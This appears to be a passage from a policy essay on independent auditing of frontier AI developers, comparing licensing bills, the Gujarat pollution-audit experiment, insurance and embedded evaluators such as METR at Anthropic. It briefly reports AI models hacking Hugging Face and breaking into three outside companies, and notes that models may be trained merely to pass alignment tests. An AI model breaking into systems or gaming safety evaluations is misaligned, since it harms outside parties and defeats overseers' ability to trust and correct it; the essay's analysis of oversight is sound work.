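California's SB 813, which Fathom backed, failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut passed a law in the spring creating a multi-year pilot, under which a certificate will help a company in court but not protect it completely. Virginia has only told a state commission to study the model, so it has not yet decided who would choose or pay an auditor. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers.

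| Scheme | Must developers take part? | Who usually chooses and pays? | Who approves the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Yes | The developer | The government |
| SB 813 (failed) | No | The developer | The state attorney general |
| Connecticut pilot | No | The developer | The consumer-protection department, for up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yes, the largest | The developer | The federal government |

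In all four, an auditor can lose its work if the government withdraws its approval or the developer hires another auditor. The second is likely to happen far more often, because it requires no evidence or hearing.

The schemes differ more over who sets the standard. Under SB 813, the accredited private organisation itself would have set the standards that developers had to meet. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model that separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter. The government sets the outcomes, and the IVO checks whether a system achieves them. SB 813 seems to have combined the roles of tester and standard-setter. The federal bill goes furthest in separating the roles. According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide how much risk is acceptable,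 working with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts.

Illinois's SB 315 takes the simpler approach of requiring large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. This does not by itself prevent a developer from picking a friendly auditor. Unless the state assigns auditors or pays them from a common fund, each developer will choose its auditor, pay it and decide whether to renew its contract, as companies do with financial audits. Illinois also has each developer write its own safety framework, so if an auditor only checks whether the developer followed that framework, the developer will have written the audit standard as well.

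### Why auditors who need clients may become lenient

AI Frontiers objects that when developers select and pay their certifiers, the certifiers have a financial reason to lower their standards. An auditor that finds more problems costs its client money and delays a release, and when the contract ends, the client can choose one that finds fewer. Lenient auditors therefore win work from strict ones, even if no one takes a bribe and every auditor sincerely believes in its methods. Staff at the remaining firms may also learn which kinds of findings annoy clients and gradually stop looking for them.

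Credit rating agencies are the usual cautionary example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark instead stress that the agencies were shielded from liability for their errors and that no government body formally oversaw them. Both explanations fit the facts, but they suggest different remedies. A licensing system would fix the problem if the main cause was missing oversight, but if it was the payments, licensed auditors would probably become lenient too.

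### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this question comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013). Gujarat required its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a government-certified audit firm, which measured the factory's pollution and reported the results to the state regulator.

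Working with the regulator, the four economists took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not reward or punish them.
3. Engineers from technical colleges returned to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditors' measurements. The economists called these visits back-checks.
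4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, when 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suited the factories. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

More honest audits gave the regulator better information and also led the factories to pollute less. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

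Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules during the same period, with the same people and equipment, and they reported more honestly under the new rules. Their reports differed depending on who had hired them, so a lack of skill does not explain the old results.

The experiment has limits as evidence about AI. The economists changed several things together, so nobody can tell how much central payment would have achieved without the back-checks. A second engineer can also measure a factory's true emission level, whereas two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model is likely to resist human control and have no comparable measurement to settle it.

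Even so, the proposals for AI leave out most of what worked in Gujarat. SB 813, the Connecticut pilot and the FRONTIER Act let the developer choose and pay the auditor, and none of them relies on random assignment. The government checks that Hadfield and Clark want would work a little like back-checks. The proposals most clearly resemble Gujarat's system in having an official list of approved auditors, but Gujarat already had that list when its auditors were reporting 7 percent instead of 59.

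### Can the threat of losing a licence keep auditors honest?

Supporters of licensing can answer that Gujarat's certification was weak and that a serious regulator would remove lenient auditors. Whether the threat of removal works depends on how often the regulator catches them. Suppose an auditor has four clients, each paying $2 million a year and likely to stay for five years, so its contracts are worth $40 million. If it honestly fails a client, it has a 50 percent chance of losing that client's $10 million, an average loss of $5 million. If it wrongly passes the client and the regulator finds out, it loses its licence and the whole $40 million. The auditor therefore does better financially by being honest if the chance of being caught is higher than one in eight.

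An auditor with only one client has $10 million at stake, so honesty is more profitable only if the chance of being caught is higher than one in two. Auditors at the frontier could easily have only one client. If six developers shared five IVOs and each IVO had at least one client, four would have exactly one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of private regulators. The government may also hesitate to revoke an auditor's licence when only a few auditors exist, especially if a developer's next release would have to wait for a replacement.

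Fathom, on the other side of the debate, has reached a similar view. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property, but concedes that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary part better. The competition that is supposed to improve auditors' methods would therefore be weakest for catastrophic risks.

Back-checks could raise the odds of catching a lenient auditor. Suppose an auditor runs 30 tests and misreports three of them, and a government laboratory repeats six chosen at random. The chance that it repeats at least one of the three is about 50 percent. That would be more than enough to deter the auditor with four clients and barely enough to deter the one with a single client. Back-checks would work for automated tests, which a laboratory can repeat from the same software and settings, but not for interviews with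 a developer's staff or judgements about how well the company responds to warnings.

### Are there enough competent auditors?

A second reply is that few organisations can examine a frontier developer at all, so rules that exclude some of them would leave nobody to do the work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield are more optimistic in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). They think METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity companies and the large audit firms already have much of the necessary talent but lack a system that requires and rewards their work.

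Two incidents show why somebody should audit AI developers. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. It found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time. The public learned of both incidents because the companies decided to reveal them.

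A shortage of auditors can protect their independence, because an auditor with more work than it can accept has little reason to please a difficult client. But this protection disappears if the developer can choose to have no audit, as it can under a voluntary scheme.

The shortage of methods is harder to solve than the shortage of people. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that discussion of auditing has advanced faster than the science. Gujarat's auditors knew what the limit was and how to measure it, whereas AI companies rarely make standard safety claims that could be proved or disproved. They publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

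This is a reason for modest expectations, but it also makes it more important who pays auditors. If the method is unsettled, a biased auditor can reach a convenient conclusion without falsifying a number, which they would have to do if the method left little room for judgement. A back-check would not find this bias.

### Would government evaluators do better?

Government evaluators avoid the main problem because they do not need to win clients. But the Federal Trade Commission closed its cigarette laboratory largely to save money, and an industry organisation took over the testing. Hadfield and Clark cite the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the US aviation regulator had approved while relying heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems. The regulator was badly underfunded, and inspectors had reported before the crashes that its oversight was inadequate. A president who dislikes one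 developer or favours another could also pressure a public evaluator more easily than a private auditor.

Hadfield and Clark go further and argue that governments are not good at developing this sort of technology. The British government's Inspect software is a strong counterexample. A more convincing argument is that governments can do this work when they fund it, but may stop funding it. Licensing private auditors does not avoid this problem, because a government still needs expensive experts to judge whether the auditors are any good.

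### Common funds and random assignment

The most direct remedy is to copy Gujarat and pay auditors from a common fund. Suppose six developers with combined revenue of $120 billion each need an audit that costs $5 million. A levy of 0.025 percent of revenue would raise the $30 million. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay $125,000 instead of $5 million, so the levy would also remove most of the disadvantage that a fixed audit fee creates for smaller companies.

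The largest developers would pay most of this levy and would have a reason to lobby for a lower one. The legislature could cut the rate, so the fund would need some protection, such as a rate fixed for several years. Somebody would also have to set the fee for an audit without a market price as a guide. If the fee is too low, auditors will do superficial work, and if it is too high, they have little reason to be efficient.

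Random assignment is possible even with few auditors, but it has drawbacks. An auditor needs months to understand how a developer trains and tests its models, and would have to start again after each move. Each move would also expose a company's secrets to another group of outsiders. And a lottery could assign biology specialists to a model whose main danger is hacking. A regulator could reduce these problems by assigning auditors for three years at a time and drawing only from those with the right skills and no close ties to the company. An auditor could become friendly with the people it examines in that time, but the developer could not end the assignment early.

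Professional discipline would cost less. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, recommends public registers of people who provide assurance, regular checks of their competence, and a complaints process with published outcomes. An auditor who signed a misleading report could then lose their career, even if their employer wanted it signed. This would help against dishonesty, but it would do less about convenient judgements, because other professionals might share them.

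### Insurance as an alternative to certification

AI Frontiers would replace developer-paid certification with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer has a reason to examine the developer carefully because it loses its own money if it underestimates a risk, while an auditor that makes the same mistake may lose nothing.

Insurers are moving away from covering AI, though. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. CSIS recommends creating a national incident database and licensing IVOs. Freedman and Hadfield similarly expect insurance markets to develop once insurers have independent assessments to rely on, so insurance may need the auditors it is meant to replace.

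Relying on insurers also works badly for the largest harms. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $1 billion a year. An insurer with $5 billion of capital cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $50 million a year, and it has too little reason to insist on better safeguards. CSIS proposes that the federal government cover catastrophic losses that private insurers cannot absorb. This might persuade insurers to return, but the government would then bear most of the risk and would need its own way to assess it.

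### AVERI and donations

Philanthropy can pay for AI auditing before any law funds it. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of frontier models. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company (Fortune, 2026). AVERI has also accepted donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, as long as they were not executives.

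Brundage described these employees as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well be sincere, and a donation from an engineer is not the same as a contract with the company. But employees often own shares, so an audit that delays a release could cost them money. METR has stopped accepting such donations. Some of AVERI's other funders, by contrast, would gain from more auditing, though not necessarily from stricter auditing. Fathom promotes IVOs, and an insurer needs somebody to assess the risks it covers.

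AVERI hopes that demand for audits will come from outside the developers. Brundage suggested that companies buying AI models might insist on an audit before relying on them, and that insurers or investors might do the same. Buyers would be a useful check on developers because they suffer if an audit misses a fault. But a bank that buys a model has more reason to pay for a test of whether it leaks customer data than for a test of whether it could help a stranger build a weapon.

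### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

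Anthropic announced the first results a month later in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators and mentions early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they examine. Six METR employees received Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

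Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as the French news report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises, but it can require METR to remove some sensitive findings, a point EconoTimes emphasises. In METR's November assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the main conclusions remained, but most of the key evidence was removed.

That assessment took little work for the size of the task. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year's work for one person. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, as in its other evaluations.

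*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

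METR's published work suggests more independence than this, because METR criticized Anthropic when it could easily have said less. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic still invited METR into its offices a few months later. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but partly disagreed about whether they had crossed the company's warning threshold.

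The stronger part of the objection is that Anthropic has power over METR, however well METR behaves. Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, provides the building and the computers, and decides which evidence the public may see. The arrangement removes the auditor's fee, but unlike Gujarat's reforms, it lets the company choose its auditor, and nobody outside has repeated METR's work on the same evidence. A developer that disliked its evaluator could let the arrangement lapse and invite a different one.

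Evaluators have begun to propose their own terms. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly report whether each one is true. This would give auditors something definite to check, which Cotra thinks they currently lack. But if developers choose the claims, they can leave out those they expect to fail, so evaluators would need the right to add some.

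A law could keep the same evaluators but protect their independence by requiring developers to give them access, letting only a public body end that access, and having an official with a security clearance rule on disputed redactions. Bank supervisors have this kind of protection because their authority comes from the state and a bank cannot make them leave. The drawback is that the government would learn some of the developers' most valuable secrets and would need officials able to tell a real trade secret from an embarrassing result.
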